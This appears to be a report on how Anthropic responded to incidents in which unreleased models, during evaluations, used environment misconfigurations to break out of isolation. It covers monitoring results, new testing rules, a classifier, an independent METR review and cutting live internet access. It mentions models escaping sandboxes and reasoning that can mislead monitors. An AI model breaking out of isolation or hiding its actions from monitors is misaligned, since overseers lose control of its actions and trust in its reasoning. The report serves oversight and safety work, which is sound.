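Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent evaluations of unreleased models. Where Anthropic's own isolation software was in use, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through it to reach something off-limits. They did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. These findings were useful warnings because a misconfiguration had also made the four incidents possible. A count of only successful break-ins would have left out these misconfigurations.

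Under new rules, outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking must verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, and state in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed. They must also continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, end any run that goes beyond its scope, and alert a person. Network activity matters because it gives a monitor evidence that the agent cannot explain away in its reasoning.

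The replay led to further changes. Anthropic said in September that it would make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it added a classifier to its internal traffic with instructions aimed at incidents like these. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, which gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. An independent investigation matters because the search counts and replay results all come from Anthropic. Preparing for outside review had already led staff to the missing transcripts.

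Bot Mutiny reports that in October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This prevents harm without depending on a monitor, but makes some tests less realistic. To show with 95% confidence that the monitoring catches at least 95% of such acts, Anthropic would have to plant 59 realistic cases and catch every one.
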